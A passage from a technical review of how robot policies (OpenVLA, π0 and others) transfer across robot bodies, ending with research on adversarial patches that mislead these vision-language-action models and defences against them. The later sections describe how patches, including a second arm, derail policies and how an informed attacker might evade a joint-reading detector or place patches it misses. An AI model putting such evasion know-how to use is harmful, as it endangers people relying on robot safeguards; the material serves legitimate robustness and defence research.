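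Policies have transferred relatively poorly in tests on real robots. *LAP* (2026) reports that OpenVLA and the base version of π0.5 consistently failed to make meaningful movements on new robots. X-VLA, a model designed for use on many robots, moved smoothly and sometimes approached the target, but never lined up the gripper accurately enough to do the task. Such a failure could come from an error in estimating the hand's position, or from commands that the new robot carries out differently.

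### How much of the loss is due to appearance?

No single percentage describes how much of the loss comes from appearance, even for one policy and one pair of arms. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, uncorrected dynamics lowered the average success of the camera-free policies on the UR5e from 92% to 54%. Among the policies that used images and gripper poses, seeing the wrong arm lowered it from 87% to 25%. Together, these two losses exceed either group's original success rate. The useful measure is how much success a policy loses to appearance after the mechanical differences have been corrected. For these small policies, appearance accounted for most of the remaining loss.

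Changing only the arm's surface, with no mechanical change, made OpenVLA fail almost completely. Surface changes reduced the performance of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT much less on average. A new robot shape probably hurts their performance more, but the whole-robot tests don't isolate the effect of shape.

An experiment with a perfect rendering of the Franka is still missing. Researchers could run π0.5 on the UR5e in LIBERO-Cross10, keep the original camera position, and correct the commands so that the gripper goes where the Franka's would have gone. The policy would see the UR5e in half the trials and a rendered Franka, with its gripper in the same place, in the other half. If success were high with the rendered Franka and near zero with the UR5e, the arm's appearance would be the main obstacle. If success were near zero in both, the cause would be the grippers or some mechanical difference that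 the correction had missed.

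## Whether training on many robots removes the dependence

If policies depend on the arm's look because their training data is narrow, training on many robots should remove the dependence. But OpenVLA learned from a large pool of robots and still failed when its arm turned black. One possible reason, besides the narrowing effect of fine-tuning, is that the pool had much less variety than you would expect from the number of robots.

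### The robots in Open X-Embodiment

*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 85% of the real trajectories in Open X-Embodiment come from four robots: the Franka, the xArm, the Kuka iiwa and Google's mobile robot. Many of the other robots appear in only one or two of the sub-datasets.

A standard way to express this imbalance is the effective number of robots,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

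where $p_i$ is robot $i$'s share of the trajectories. For 22 equally common robots it is 22. If four robots split 85% of the data equally and the other 18 split the rest equally, it is about 5.5, and any less even split makes it lower. By this measure, the collection has no more variety than five or six equally common robots would give.

*RoboJEPA* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on this collection, lists the sizes of some sub-datasets:

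| Sub-dataset | Robot | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Opt | Kuka | 920,000 |
| QT-Opt | Kuka | 580,000 |
| RT-1 | Google robot | 87,000 |
| BridgeData V2 | WidowX | 60,000 |
| BC-Z | Google robot | 43,500 |
| FMB | Franka | 8,600 |
| RoboNet, Franka part | Franka | 7,800 |

All the published counts show a few arms dominating, but they disagree on the details. The two Kuka sub-datasets add up to 1.5 million trajectories, more than the 1.4 million real manipulation trajectories that Ji and colleagues count in the whole collection. O'Neill and colleagues originally ranked the xArm and Google's robot first. The unit also matters, since QT-Opt has almost seven times as many trajectories as RT-1 but only a little over twice as many hours.

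Newer collections can also be lopsided. *RoboMIND* (2024) introduced 107,000 trajectories from four kinds of robot, and 49.2% of them come from the Franka.

Ji and colleagues worry that policies trained on data pooled from many robots overfit to the particular pairings of robot and scene in that data. They note that these policies often still need fine-tuning for a new robot, even one that looks and moves much like a robot in the training data.

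### Nine robots in every scene

Ji and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Mirage* and *RoVi-Aug*, tried to break those pairings by cross-painting on a large scale. They took 16 sub-datasets, each filmed with a single robot, and repainted each one to show up to nine robots. Fourteen include all nine, and the other two leave out the small WidowX, which couldn't reach most of the positions.

*Mirage* renders a new arm over the old one, which requires accurate camera positions. Most of these recordings lack them, so the team adapted the procedure in two places.

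The software finds the original robot's pixels by combining an outline from a segmentation model, fine-tuned on 20 trajectories from each sub-dataset, with one that a simulator produces from the robot's recorded pose. It shifts the simulated outline to best overlap the segmentation model's, discards stray pixels and merges the two. When a new arm can't reach part of the original gripper path, the software moves the arm's base until the largest error is below 1 cm, or discards the trajectory if that fails.

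The repainted dataset has 4.44 million trajectories, but they come from only 550,000 demonstrations. Repainting adds no new tasks, rooms or gripper movements, which is useful here because the robot's body varies while nearly everything else stays the same. If training samples all nine robots equally often in each scene, the robot's identity gives no information about the task, which is the condition the narrow-data explanation requires for removing the dependence.

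Repainting leaves one clue to which sub-dataset an image came from. Each sub-dataset has one filmed robot and up to eight rendered ones, so a WidowX that looks filmed still indicates the Bridge data.

The pipeline also doesn't accurately model occlusion, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. It pastes a flat image of the robot into a flat image of the scene. When a gripper closes on a carrot, the carrot should hide part of the far finger, but the pasted finger may cover the carrot instead. The errors are likely to occur around the point of contact, where the policy needs the most precise information.

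### More bodies, same demonstrations

Before repainting the real data, the team ran a simulation with the five tasks that *Mirage* had used. They took 200 Franka demonstrations per task and repainted the robot as a UR5e, a Kinova, a Sawyer and a Jaco. They then trained small policies on different combinations and tested each policy 100 times per task.

The most relevant test held one robot out of training. Policies trained only on the Franka did poorly on the held-out robot. Painting one other robot into the training images helped moderately, and only for some held-out robots. Painting in three others helped substantially for all four held-out robots, and often brought the policy close to one trained on images with the test robot itself painted in. Every policy learned from the same 200 demonstrations, so the improvement must come from the extra robots in the images or from something that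 varied with them.

Once the test robot was in the training data, adding more robots improved performance little. Policies trained only on the test robot's painted version succeeded in 26% to 65% of trials, depending on the robot. Adding the original Franka data raised the success rate by 9% to 19%. Adding the other three painted robots gave the best result in 60% of cases, but the gains were small.

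Painting also helped on the unchanged Franka. When the team added shadows or covered parts of the image with black rectangles, policies trained on more robots performed better. Ji and colleagues suggest that varied robots lead a policy to attend to the spatial relation between gripper and object instead of the arm's texture. But the result suggests that some of the benefit is general robustness to unusual images. Comparing these policies with ones trained on images with equally varied tables would show how much of the gain on new robots comes from varying the arm.

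### OpenVLA and π0 on a repainted Bridge

For the real-robot test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA (with the OpenVLA-OFT recipe) and π0 on the Bridge data, which was filmed with a WidowX. They trained one version of each model on the original data, another on the data repainted as a Franka and a UR5e, and a third on the data with all the repainted robots. All versions had the same number of training steps and a single third-person view, with the camera placed roughly where it had been in the Bridge recordings. The researchers also waited for the Franka to reach each target position before sending the next command, which reduces the effect of differences between controllers.

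The versions trained on the original data did relatively badly on a real Franka. The team attributes this to the change from a black WidowX gripper to a white Franka one. If they are right, OpenVLA's earlier training on many real Franka recordings from other laboratories was not enough to make it treat the two robots as interchangeable in this scene.

Painting in two robots improved every task, and painting in all of them did best overall, with average gains of 24% for OpenVLA-OFT and 45% for π0. With a modified Robotiq gripper with coloured pads, the two policies averaged 75% and 82%.

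The abstract describes the gains as improvements on "previously unseen robot–gripper combinations". The combinations and the coloured pads were new, but the policies were never tested on an unfamiliar arm. The test arm was always a Franka, and the repainted data contained many Frankas, as well as ordinary Robotiq grippers mounted on other arms. The scores also include partial credit, with 0.5 for a successful grasp and 0.8 for carrying the object towards the right place, so 82% doesn't mean that the robot finished 82% of its tasks. Each policy had 40 trials per gripper.

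The team also tried repainting the images with a diffusion model, as *RoVi-Aug* does, and final performance dropped by 27% to 30%. The generated grippers were sometimes in the wrong place, which misleads the policy about where the hand was when the demonstrator acted. The accuracy of each repainted image therefore matters as well as the number of robots.

### Are general-purpose features already good enough?

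Modern image encoders are trained on enormous collections of photographs, so their features might already be independent of which robot is in view. *UniLatent* (2026) tests this directly.

The researchers trained policies on 300 simulated Franka demonstrations per task and ran them on an xArm and a Sawyer without further training. The tasks were to close a box lid, put a cup in a bowl and push a ball into a goal. The camera and scene stayed the same. One version used a frozen DINOv2 encoder for every robot, and another learned its visual features from the Franka images alone. These are average success rates (in %) over the three tasks, with 100 trials per task and robot:

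| Method | Franka | xArm | Sawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned from Franka images | 89 | 1 | 2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 93 | 18 | 6 |
| Demonstrations translated into images of the new robot | 93 | 56 | 33 |
| *UniLatent* | 93 | 82 | 70 |

Frozen DINOv2 helped a little, mostly with the box lid, where it reached 40% on the xArm and 16% on the Sawyer. But its features still vary too much between robots for a policy to ignore the change. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a probe can read an arm's pose from the features of a related encoder. The features could encode every robot's pose but do so differently for each robot, so a rule learned on one would give wrong answers on another.

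*UniLatent* tries to remove that difference. Its developers rendered about 100,000 pairs of images in which two robots hold their grippers in the same pose, in the same scene, and added about 10,000 pairs with the test tasks' objects. They then trained a new encoder for the source robot, $E_S$, to reproduce the features that frozen DINOv2, $E_T$, gives for the target robot:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert E_S(o_S)-E_T(o_T)\rVert^2$$

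Here $o_S$ and $o_T$ are the two images in a pair. The policy learns from Franka demonstrations encoded by $E_S$. When it runs on the xArm, $E_T$ encodes the images. If the alignment is good, the policy gets the features it would have got if the demonstrations had come from an xArm.

Average success on the two new robots rose from 12% with unaligned DINOv2 to 76% with alignment, compared with 93% on the Franka. Alignment changes only the visual features, so most of the loss on the new robots must have come from those features and not from differences in reach or grip.

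The alignment worked much less well when the training pairs showed gripper poses sampled without regard to real manipulation. On the box-lid task, success fell from 93% to 60% on the xArm and from 81% to 32% on the Sawyer. The encoder had apparently learned a correspondence that held best near its training poses, rather than a general rule for ignoring the robot.

In real-hardware tests of transfer from an xArm to a Franka, with ten Franka demonstrations per task, *UniLatent* succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and a *RoVi-Aug* baseline in 23, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A policy trained only on the Franka demonstrations succeeded in 11.

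Another experiment tested whether a second source robot helps. On the box-lid task, 100 demonstrations from either a Franka or a Sawyer gave about 64% success on the xArm. Combining the two sets gave 91%, but 200 demonstrations from the Franka alone gave 92%. With the features already aligned, the improvement came from having more demonstrations, and it made little difference which robot supplied them.

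### From human hands to robot hands

In *LACE*, Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) study a larger change of body, from a human hand to a four-fingered robot hand. They first measured how well DINOv3 features match corresponding parts. They took the feature vector at, say, the thumb in one image, found the most similar square in another image, and measured its distance from the true thumb. The average error was 23 pixels between two images of the robot hand, 35 between two human hands, and 87 between a human and a robot hand. They also remark that the encoder usually groups the robot's parts by surface features, such as white fingertips.

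Their remedy trains the encoder on labelled body parts. Suppose image $a$ shows a robot hand and image $b$ a human one. Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the thumb's feature vectors in the two images, and let $Z_a$ hold the vectors for all the squares of image $a$. Then

$$P=\mathrm{softmax}(z_a^{\top}Z_a/\tau),\qquad Q=\mathrm{softmax}(z_b^{\top}Z_a/\tau),\qquad \mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$$

$P$ describes which parts of the robot image resemble the robot's thumb, and $Q$ describes which parts resemble the human's thumb. The loss is zero when $P$ and $Q$ match, and $\tau$ controls how sharply they concentrate on the most similar parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes $P$, which keeps the target stable. A second term limits how much the other relations between image features can change.

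The robot labels came from a single demonstration, because software can calculate where each joint should appear. Training reduced the error between human and robot hands from 87 to 19 pixels, or to 24 pixels with only one labelled robot frame.

Jang and colleagues then tested whether this helped a policy pick up a toy dinosaur. The policy located the robot's hand and the toy in the image, and a fixed routine did the grasping. It received no joint readings, so the test concerns vision alone. The team trained it on 200 human demonstrations and different numbers of robot demonstrations. In some tests they added a distracting object that had appeared only in the human data. Each success rate (in %) comes from 20 trials:

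| Robot demonstrations | DINOv3 | Aligned | DINOv3, distractor | Aligned, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 65 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 65 | 40 | 65 |

The policy in the bottom row learned from pooled data from both kinds of body, but with the ordinary encoder it still succeeded much less often than the aligned version. Pooling did not produce shared features by itself, at least with so little data.

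A separate test supports the self-location explanation. A simple readout trained on human images to locate the hand and the object, using ordinary DINOv3 features, found the robot's hand in 3.2% of robot images and the object in 57.9%. Changing the body mainly impaired hand localisation. Alignment could also do some harm, since two of the three aligned encoders, trained with different backgrounds, gave worse object localisation than the original.

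### Teaching a policy what different robots have in common

Alignment methods need matched images or labelled body parts for each robot. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead had a policy also predict things that should look similar for any robot doing a task. These were boxes around the relevant objects, short descriptions of the next movement (such as "move left and down"), and the path the gripper would follow across the image.

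The policy, MiniVLA with one third-person camera, first learned four simulated kitchen tasks from a Kuka iiwa, a Kinova and a UR5e. The team then added 50 demonstrations per task from one of three target robots: a Franka or a Jaco, both with a type of gripper that the earlier robots had used, or a Franka with its own gripper, which was new to the policy.

Every kind of extra prediction helped overall, and gripper paths usually helped most. The policy didn't need to make these predictions while it was running, so the benefit came mainly from training.

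On three of the four tasks, the benefit also grew with the amount of data from other robots. The extra predictions raised success by 5% with no such data, 15% with 900 demonstrations per task and 19% with 3,000. On the fourth task, turning on a tap, the gain fell from 22% to 1%, perhaps because taps vary too little for the additional data to matter. Both datasets came from the same three robots and differed only in the number of demonstrations, so these results don't show whether the benefit grows with the number of robots.

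With the familiar gripper, 3,000 demonstrations from other robots often helped as much as 900 from the target robot, but they helped much less with the new gripper.

Sridhar and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to two real arms. Data from the three simulated robots improved task progress by only 7% over training on the target robots alone. When the policy also learned the extra predictions, progress rose by a further 28%. Without the other robots' data, the extra predictions added only 8%. The pooled data therefore helped mostly when the objective trained the policy to connect one robot's behaviour with another's. Yang, Finn and Sadigh's matched demonstrations had served a similar purpose.

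### Measuring whether features reveal the robot

A classifier can test whether features still identify the robot. Let $e$ be the robot's identity and $z$ the features. Their mutual information is

$$I(e;z)=H(e)-H(e\mid z)$$

A classifier that guesses $e$ from $z$ has an average log loss of at least $H(e\mid z)$. Subtracting that loss from $H(e)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the leakage. With four equally common robots, $H(e)$ is 2 bits. If the classifier's loss on new data is 0.5 bits, the features carry at least 1.5 bits about the robot. A loss of 2 bits would not rule out leakage, because a better classifier might detect it.

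*SCAR* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train features but measured the leakage less directly. Its system takes a video of a robot, compresses each movement into a short code, and uses the codes to generate video of what happens next. Ideally a code describes the movement and not the robot, so that the system can use codes from one robot to generate video of another.

To make the codes reveal less about which robot they came from, researchers trained a classifier to guess the robot from the codes, and trained the part of the system that produces the codes to make the classifier fail. A second penalty limited how much information each code could hold.

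The leakage test applied codes from videos of three robots to scenes containing a Franka, with 50 pairs of videos for each source robot. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the four robots in single frames, did so with 97.1% accuracy. It was run only on the newly generated frames, because the earlier frames were real pictures of the Franka and would have made the leakage look smaller.

With both penalties instead of neither, the average probability the classifier gave the source robot fell from 0.102 to 0.074, and the probability it gave the correct robot, the Franka, rose from 0.811 to 0.833.

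The improvement is modest, and it was measured only on the generated frames. The classifier could detect the source robot only if some of the robot's appearance had reached the video, so the codes might still identify the robot in a way that the video generator ignores. Liu, Feng and colleagues also give no score for real Franka frames, which would show how much of the remaining 0.074 is ordinary classifier error. A new classifier trained on the finished codes would measure the leakage more directly.

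### Does identifying the robot harm control?

Features that identify the robot can be useful. Suppose one unit of command moves robot A by 1 cm and robot B by 0.6 cm, and both need to move 3 cm. The correct commands are 3 for A and 5 for B. A policy that can't tell the robots apart, trained with squared error on equal amounts of data from each, will output 4 for both. Robot A then goes 1 cm too far and robot B stops 0.6 cm short. Open X-Embodiment has this problem because its actions are not aligned across robots.

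The harm depends on how the policy identifies the robot. If it relies on colour, painting robot A like robot B makes the policy output 5, and the arm moves 2 cm too far. If it relies on a label in the instruction, the new paint need not change its output. Both policies have features that reveal which robot is in use, and a classifier that identifies the robot from those features would score them the same.

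Training the codes only to hide the robot's identity can also make its commands harder to recover from them. Liu, Feng and colleagues trained a simple model to recover the robot's actual commands from the codes. On new trajectories, its squared error was 0.149 with neither penalty, 0.163 when they trained only against the classifier, and 0.134 with both penalties.

Their theoretical analysis gives idealised conditions under which the codes become statistically independent of the robot, but recovering the shared action from a code still requires knowing which robot produced it. For example, two robots might each use codes 1 and 2 equally often, with code 1 meaning "left" on one and "right" on the other. No classifier could identify the robot from a single code, yet the codes would be useless for transferring a movement between robots. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee that the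 features are shared, and a policy with a high score may still work.

### Do shared features emerge with scale?

Explicit alignment may become unnecessary once the pretraining data is varied enough. The best evidence comes from work involving Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first released in December 2025, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) pretrained VLA models on different fractions of a large robot dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of robot data and human video, treating the human as another robot.

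One study tested models in four situations that appeared only in the human videos. The videos didn't help models trained with none or a quarter of the pretraining data, but they helped considerably with three quarters or all of it, and nearly doubled performance when pretraining was sufficiently diverse. Data from a UR5 robot arm also helped a different robot about as much as human video did, so the effect isn't limited to human data.

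The researchers also mapped the models' internal features in two dimensions. Features from human and robot data formed separate clusters in models with little pretraining, and overlapped more as pretraining increased. Physical Intelligence reports that this overlap correlates with performance on the generalisation tasks. The researchers conclude that diverse pretraining produces features that do not depend on the body, which they call "embodiment-agnostic".

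The improvement in performance is more convincing than the explanation, because a two-dimensional map can hide a difference that a classifier would find. For example, if two clouds of points spread widely in nine directions and sit slightly apart in a tenth, most points will have neighbours from both clouds. The map will therefore mix them, even though a single cut across the tenth direction separates them perfectly. A classifier trained on the models' features would test the explanation better.

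It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the number of robots, because scenes and tasks became more varied at the same time. Shi, Chen and colleagues' results with the AgiBot suggest that varied scenes can produce much of the effect even when every demonstration comes from one robot.

### Ignoring the arm, or recognising more arms

A policy trained on more robots could improve either by learning that an arm's look is irrelevant or by learning to recognise a wider range of arms.

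A policy that succeeds on an unseen robot may have learned to ignore the robot's look, or it may have trained on a robot that looks similar. Suppose each available arm's look is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and a policy works with any look within 0.1 of one it has trained on. One training arm covers at most a fifth of the line, and four well-spaced arms cover four fifths. As training arms were added, tests on new arms chosen at random from this range would show steady improvement, as if the policy were learning to ignore looks, but it would still fail with an arm at 1.5.

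Ji and colleagues' results fit this picture fairly well. Adding one robot helped on some held-out robots but not others, as expected if it helped mainly with arms that resemble it. Adding three helped on all of them. In Sridhar and colleagues' experiments, an unfamiliar gripper remained a problem even with 3,000 demonstrations per task. The main evidence for indifference is that painted robots also made policies more tolerant of shadows and black rectangles, a benefit that has nothing to do with recognising arms.

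Many policies should not ignore the robot's appearance completely. A policy without joint readings has to locate the robot's hand in the camera image, as Suh and colleagues' hidden-robot tests showed, and training it to predict the gripper's path, as Sridhar and colleagues did, presumably makes it better at this. A realistic goal for varied training is to teach the policy to locate the hand without relying on its paint or exact shape. The success of *Shadow*'s plain silhouettes suggests that this is possible, at least for paint.

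Current evidence suggests that policies trained on many robots learn to recognise more arms rather than to ignore how an arm looks. One could test this by plotting a policy's success against how different a new arm looks from the nearest one in its training data, with the mechanics held fixed. If the policy ignores appearance, success should stay level, even for an arm covered in patterned gift wrap. If it has only learned to recognise more arms, success should fall as the difference grows, and adding robots to the training data should shift where the drop occurs but not eliminate it.

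## What the dependence means for attacks and defences

Because every task involves the arm, a policy's reliance on seeing it could explain why one patch disrupts many tasks, including tasks the attacker has never seen.

Some patches also transfer between models, but reliance on the arm explains this less well. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's visual encoder comes from OpenVLA, so the two models probably share many weaknesses unrelated to the arm.

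### Scoring how robot-like a patch is

To measure the resemblance without relying on human judgment, Wang, Xu and Li devised a score that uses the policy's own visual features. They took 1,000 frames from the training demonstrations for each LIBERO task set and sorted the squares of each image into robot and background. They then computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the feature vectors in each group. For a new square with feature vector $z$, the distance from the robot group is

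$$D_R(z)=(z-\mu_R)^{\top}\Sigma_R^{-1}(z-\mu_R)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ is from the average robot square relative to how much robot squares normally vary. They computed the distance from the background group, $D_B$, in the same way. The robot-likeness score is the difference:

$$R(z)=D_B(z)-D_R(z)$$

This is the measure behind their finding that an action-error patch creates robot-like features where it sits, an effect they call a "phantom robot".

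The "robot" group includes only squares showing the wrist, palm and gripper, so the forearm and elbow count as background. The encoder's representation of the patch therefore resembled that of the robot's hand, even though people had described similar patches as arm joints. This fits the self-location explanation, in which the hand matters most.

A patch can also score high without its features closely matching the robot's. Suppose each feature vector were a single number, averaging 10 for robot squares and 0 for background squares, with a variance of 4 in both groups. An average robot square would score $25-0=25$. A patch with a value of 30 would score $225-100=125$, although it is ten standard deviations from the average robot square. A high-scoring patch may therefore exaggerate whatever distinguishes the robot from the background, much as the toaster patch was more salient than a real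 toaster. $D_R$ alone would show whether the patch's features fall within the range of a real robot's.

### Adding a second arm

Wang, Xu and Li also added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the scene without optimising its appearance. The success rates (in %) were:

| Policy and scene | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, normal | 78 | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| OpenVLA, second arm | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
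| π0, normal | 95 | 95 | 93 | 85 |
| π0, second arm | 59 | 61 | 36 | 25 |

The second arm almost completely disabled OpenVLA and halved π0's average success rate, even though π0 receives joint readings and a wrist image.

The π0 results are particularly relevant to transfer between tasks because the team optimised its patches using only the Spatial tasks. An EDPA patch, which scrambles visual features without considering actions, reduced π0's success on those tasks from 95% to 72%. It had essentially no effect on the Object and Goal tasks, where the second arm did great damage. VLA-Hijack, which tries to suppress the real arm's features and imitate them elsewhere, carried over to all four task sets. We would expect this if the arm is a weakness common to many tasks and other disruptions are more task-specific.

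However, an arm is also a large object that is unfamiliar to both policies in that position. A desk lamp of the same size with similar joints would have been a useful control. Testing second arms of different makes and colours would also show whether any arm disrupts the policy or only a copy of its training robot.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can mislead the visual encoder, but it can't change what the robot's joint sensors measure. Wang, Xu and Li built a defence on this. It compares where the hand should appear in the image with where the visual features suggest it is:

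1. The software samples points on the surface of a 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper. It uses the joint readings to work out where those points are in space, and the camera's calibration to project them into the image. It sets $m_k=1$ for every image square $k$ that contains a projected point, and $m_k=0$ for the rest.
2. It computes the robot-likeness score $R_k$ of every square and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

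$$\rho_k=\frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

3. It measures the gap between the two locations:

$$G=\sqrt{\sum_k \rho_k\min_{j:\,m_j=1}\lVert p_k-p_j\rVert^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the centre of square $k$. If all the weight falls on the expected squares, $G=0$. If half of it moves to a patch eight squares away, $G=\sqrt{0.5\times 8^2}$, or about 5.7 squares.

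4. If $G$ exceeds a threshold, the software reports an attack and looks for the pixels responsible. To do this, it calculates how strongly each pixel affects $G$, averaging over 16 noisy copies of the image:

$$A(u,v)=\left\lVert\frac{1}{16}\sum_{l=1}^{16}\frac{\partial G(I+\eta_l)}{\partial I(u,v)}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $I(u,v)$ is the colour of the pixel at $(u,v)$ and $\eta_l$ is random noise.

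5. It ranks the squares by their influence, leaving out those where the hand should be. It then masks them one at a time until $G$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a set limit. Masking a square stops the encoder's other squares from drawing information from it.

The policy then acts on what remains of the image. The defence needs no retraining or examples of attacks. To set the threshold, the team pasted random-noise patches into clean training images and chose a value that flagged fewer than 5% of them.

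OpenVLA itself still receives no joint readings. The defence uses them only to check the features on which OpenVLA bases its actions.

### How well the check works

The team measured detection on individual frames by the probability that an attacked frame has a larger gap than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the task sets, this probability was at least 0.986 for every optimised patch on both policies. For the second arm, it was 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0.

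The check isn't always better than existing methods. Deep kNN, which looks for unusual visual features without using joint readings, scored 0.94 to 0.99 on OpenVLA's optimised patches and slightly outperformed the new check on π0's patches. Joint readings helped most with the second arm, which looks natural. Deep kNN scored 0.78 and 0.71 on it, and four other vision-only defences were mostly close to chance.

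With the chosen threshold, the software detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0. It also flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. At the OpenVLA rate, a run of 200 control steps would contain about three false alarms, but these seem to do little harm. The table gives average success rates (in %) over the four task sets, and the defence did not noticeably affect success when there was no attack:

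| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, defended | π0 | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| Large action error | 0 | 64 | – | – |
| Wrong direction | 5 | 62 | – | – |
| EDPA | 0 | 62 | 82 | 92 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2 | 62 | 21 | 89 |
| Second arm | 4 | 60 | 45 | 83 |

(The two blank rows are attacks on OpenVLA's action tokens, which π0 doesn't use.)

On the real WidowX arm, the software detected the wrong-direction patch in all 20 attacked trials. The robot completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 5 without the defence.

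This recovery is impressive, but it does little to explain why the patches work. Masking hides the patch from the encoder, so it should restore success whatever the patch was doing. The detection results are more informative because they show that very different attacks all disturb the features the encoder normally uses to represent the hand. But this disturbance may be a side effect in some attacks, particularly those that change features across the whole image.

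#### Unusual scenes and informed attackers

The check still separated clean from attacked frames when the team changed the lighting and background without adjusting the detector. The detection score stayed at 0.905 or above for every attack and task set. This score measures how well the check ranks frames, not how often the original threshold would raise a false alarm in a new room.

The experiments didn't include repainting the robot, the most relevant change here. The detector learned what the hand looks like from the training robot, so a new colour might make the hand's features less robot-like and cause a false alarm. Repainting the robot would also help in studying the bias. If $G$ grew after a repaint with the arm's pose fixed, that would show that the features locating the hand depend on its colour. If $G$ stayed near zero while the actions changed, the bias would have to come from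 somewhere else.

An attacker who knows about the check could try to avoid it. The team optimised action-error patches for OpenVLA's Spatial tasks with a penalty on the gap $G$. With a small penalty, the patches remained effective but were easy to detect. A large penalty made them harder to detect but only about as effective as random noise. The team had found the same trade-off when they penalised changes to the real robot's features. Both results suggest that this attack depends on disturbing how the policy perceives the robot, but they don't show that every attack does. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that a patch aimed at how the policy perceives a particular object could escape detection.

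The check might also miss a patch stuck to the gripper itself, because weight on the squares where the hand should be adds nothing to the gap $G$, and the software never masks those squares. It did work for patches only one to three squares from the hand, with scores of at least 0.90.

#### The need for a calibrated camera

The first step works only if the software has the camera's exact position and angle and an accurate model of how its lens maps space onto the image. If someone knocks the camera, the projected hand lands in the wrong place and the gap grows even without an attack. In simulation, the gap distinguished a camera turned by 3 degrees from an unmoved one with a score of 0.85 for OpenVLA and 0.88 for π0. At 5 degrees, both scores were about 0.95.

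Wang, Xu and Li present this as an additional use, since a moved camera is itself a common cause of failure. But the check can't distinguish a bumped camera from an attack. After a bump, the software may start masking parts of the image that the policy needs, so an operator would have to recalibrate the camera.

### Retraining the encoder

Xu and colleagues, who developed EDPA, instead retrained OpenVLA's encoder to ignore patches. Their objective was

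$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\alpha\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ is the retrained one, $v$ is a clean image, and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second trains the encoder to produce the same features when a patch is present. The team weighted the terms equally and left the rest of OpenVLA unchanged.

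They used patches from every stage of EDPA's optimisation, and restarted from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder didn't just learn to ignore one pattern. The average failure rates (in %) over the four LIBERO task sets were:

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| Large action error | 97.4 | 78.3 |
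| Wrong direction | 97.4 | 61.4 |

Retraining the encoder reduced failure under EDPA by 34.2 points, though Xu and colleagues found that it also increased failure on clean images by 1.6 points. The encoder also became more robust to two kinds of patch that weren't used in the retraining. But the protection was uneven, and EDPA still caused failure in 91.2% of the long tasks.

Random noise became almost harmless. The failure rate it caused fell by about 20 points, so more than half of the improvement against EDPA may reflect a general tolerance of conspicuous patches. The rest could involve arm-like features, but this experiment can't show that.

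The retraining also isn't designed to remove embodiment-specific bias. It teaches the encoder to match the original encoder's features, including any dependence on the training robot's look. Even if the retraining worked perfectly, the policy would resist patches but might do just as badly as the original with a repainted arm, so resistance to patches is a poor measure of whether a policy still depends on its robot's appearance.

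Under the same three optimised attacks, the failure rate was about 36% to 38% with the defence that uses joint readings, compared with 61% to 78% with the retrained encoder. This comparison is only rough because the two teams ran different tests. The retrained encoder is more practical in that it needs neither a calibrated camera nor access to the joint sensors.

### Patches that don't look like arms

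In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that a patch transfers better if it resembles a robot. They developed UPA-RFAS, an attack that broadly disturbs a model's visual features and how it links them to the instruction. They made patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO task sets normally succeeded in 98% of trials. Its success rate fell to 41% with an action-error patch made from simulated images, and to 6% with a UPA-RFAS patch.

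Lu, Yu and colleagues observed that the action-error patches closely resembled the robot's gripper, and they interpret this as overfitting to a particular robot and scene. They say their own patch "avoids object mimicry". On this view, a patch's resemblance to a robot arm suggests that it will transfer badly.

Yet Wang, Xu and Li found that UPA-RFAS also creates robot-like features at the patch's location. The two findings are compatible because the encoder can map a pattern to robot-like features even if the pattern looks abstract to people. This makes the arm hypothesis harder to test by looking at patches.

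Lu, Yu and colleagues explain transfer between models by a more general similarity in their features. If the second model's features are roughly a linear function of the first's, $f_2(x)=Af_1(x)+e(x)$, then a patch that changes the first model's features by $\Delta_1$ changes the second's by $\Delta_2$, where

$$\lVert\Delta_2\rVert\ \geq\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta_1\rVert-\varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the leftover term $e$ can change. In their data, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the second model's features. The inequality is weak evidence, because $\sigma_{\min}$ can be close to zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. But the idea is plausible, and it doesn't require the shared features to represent an arm.

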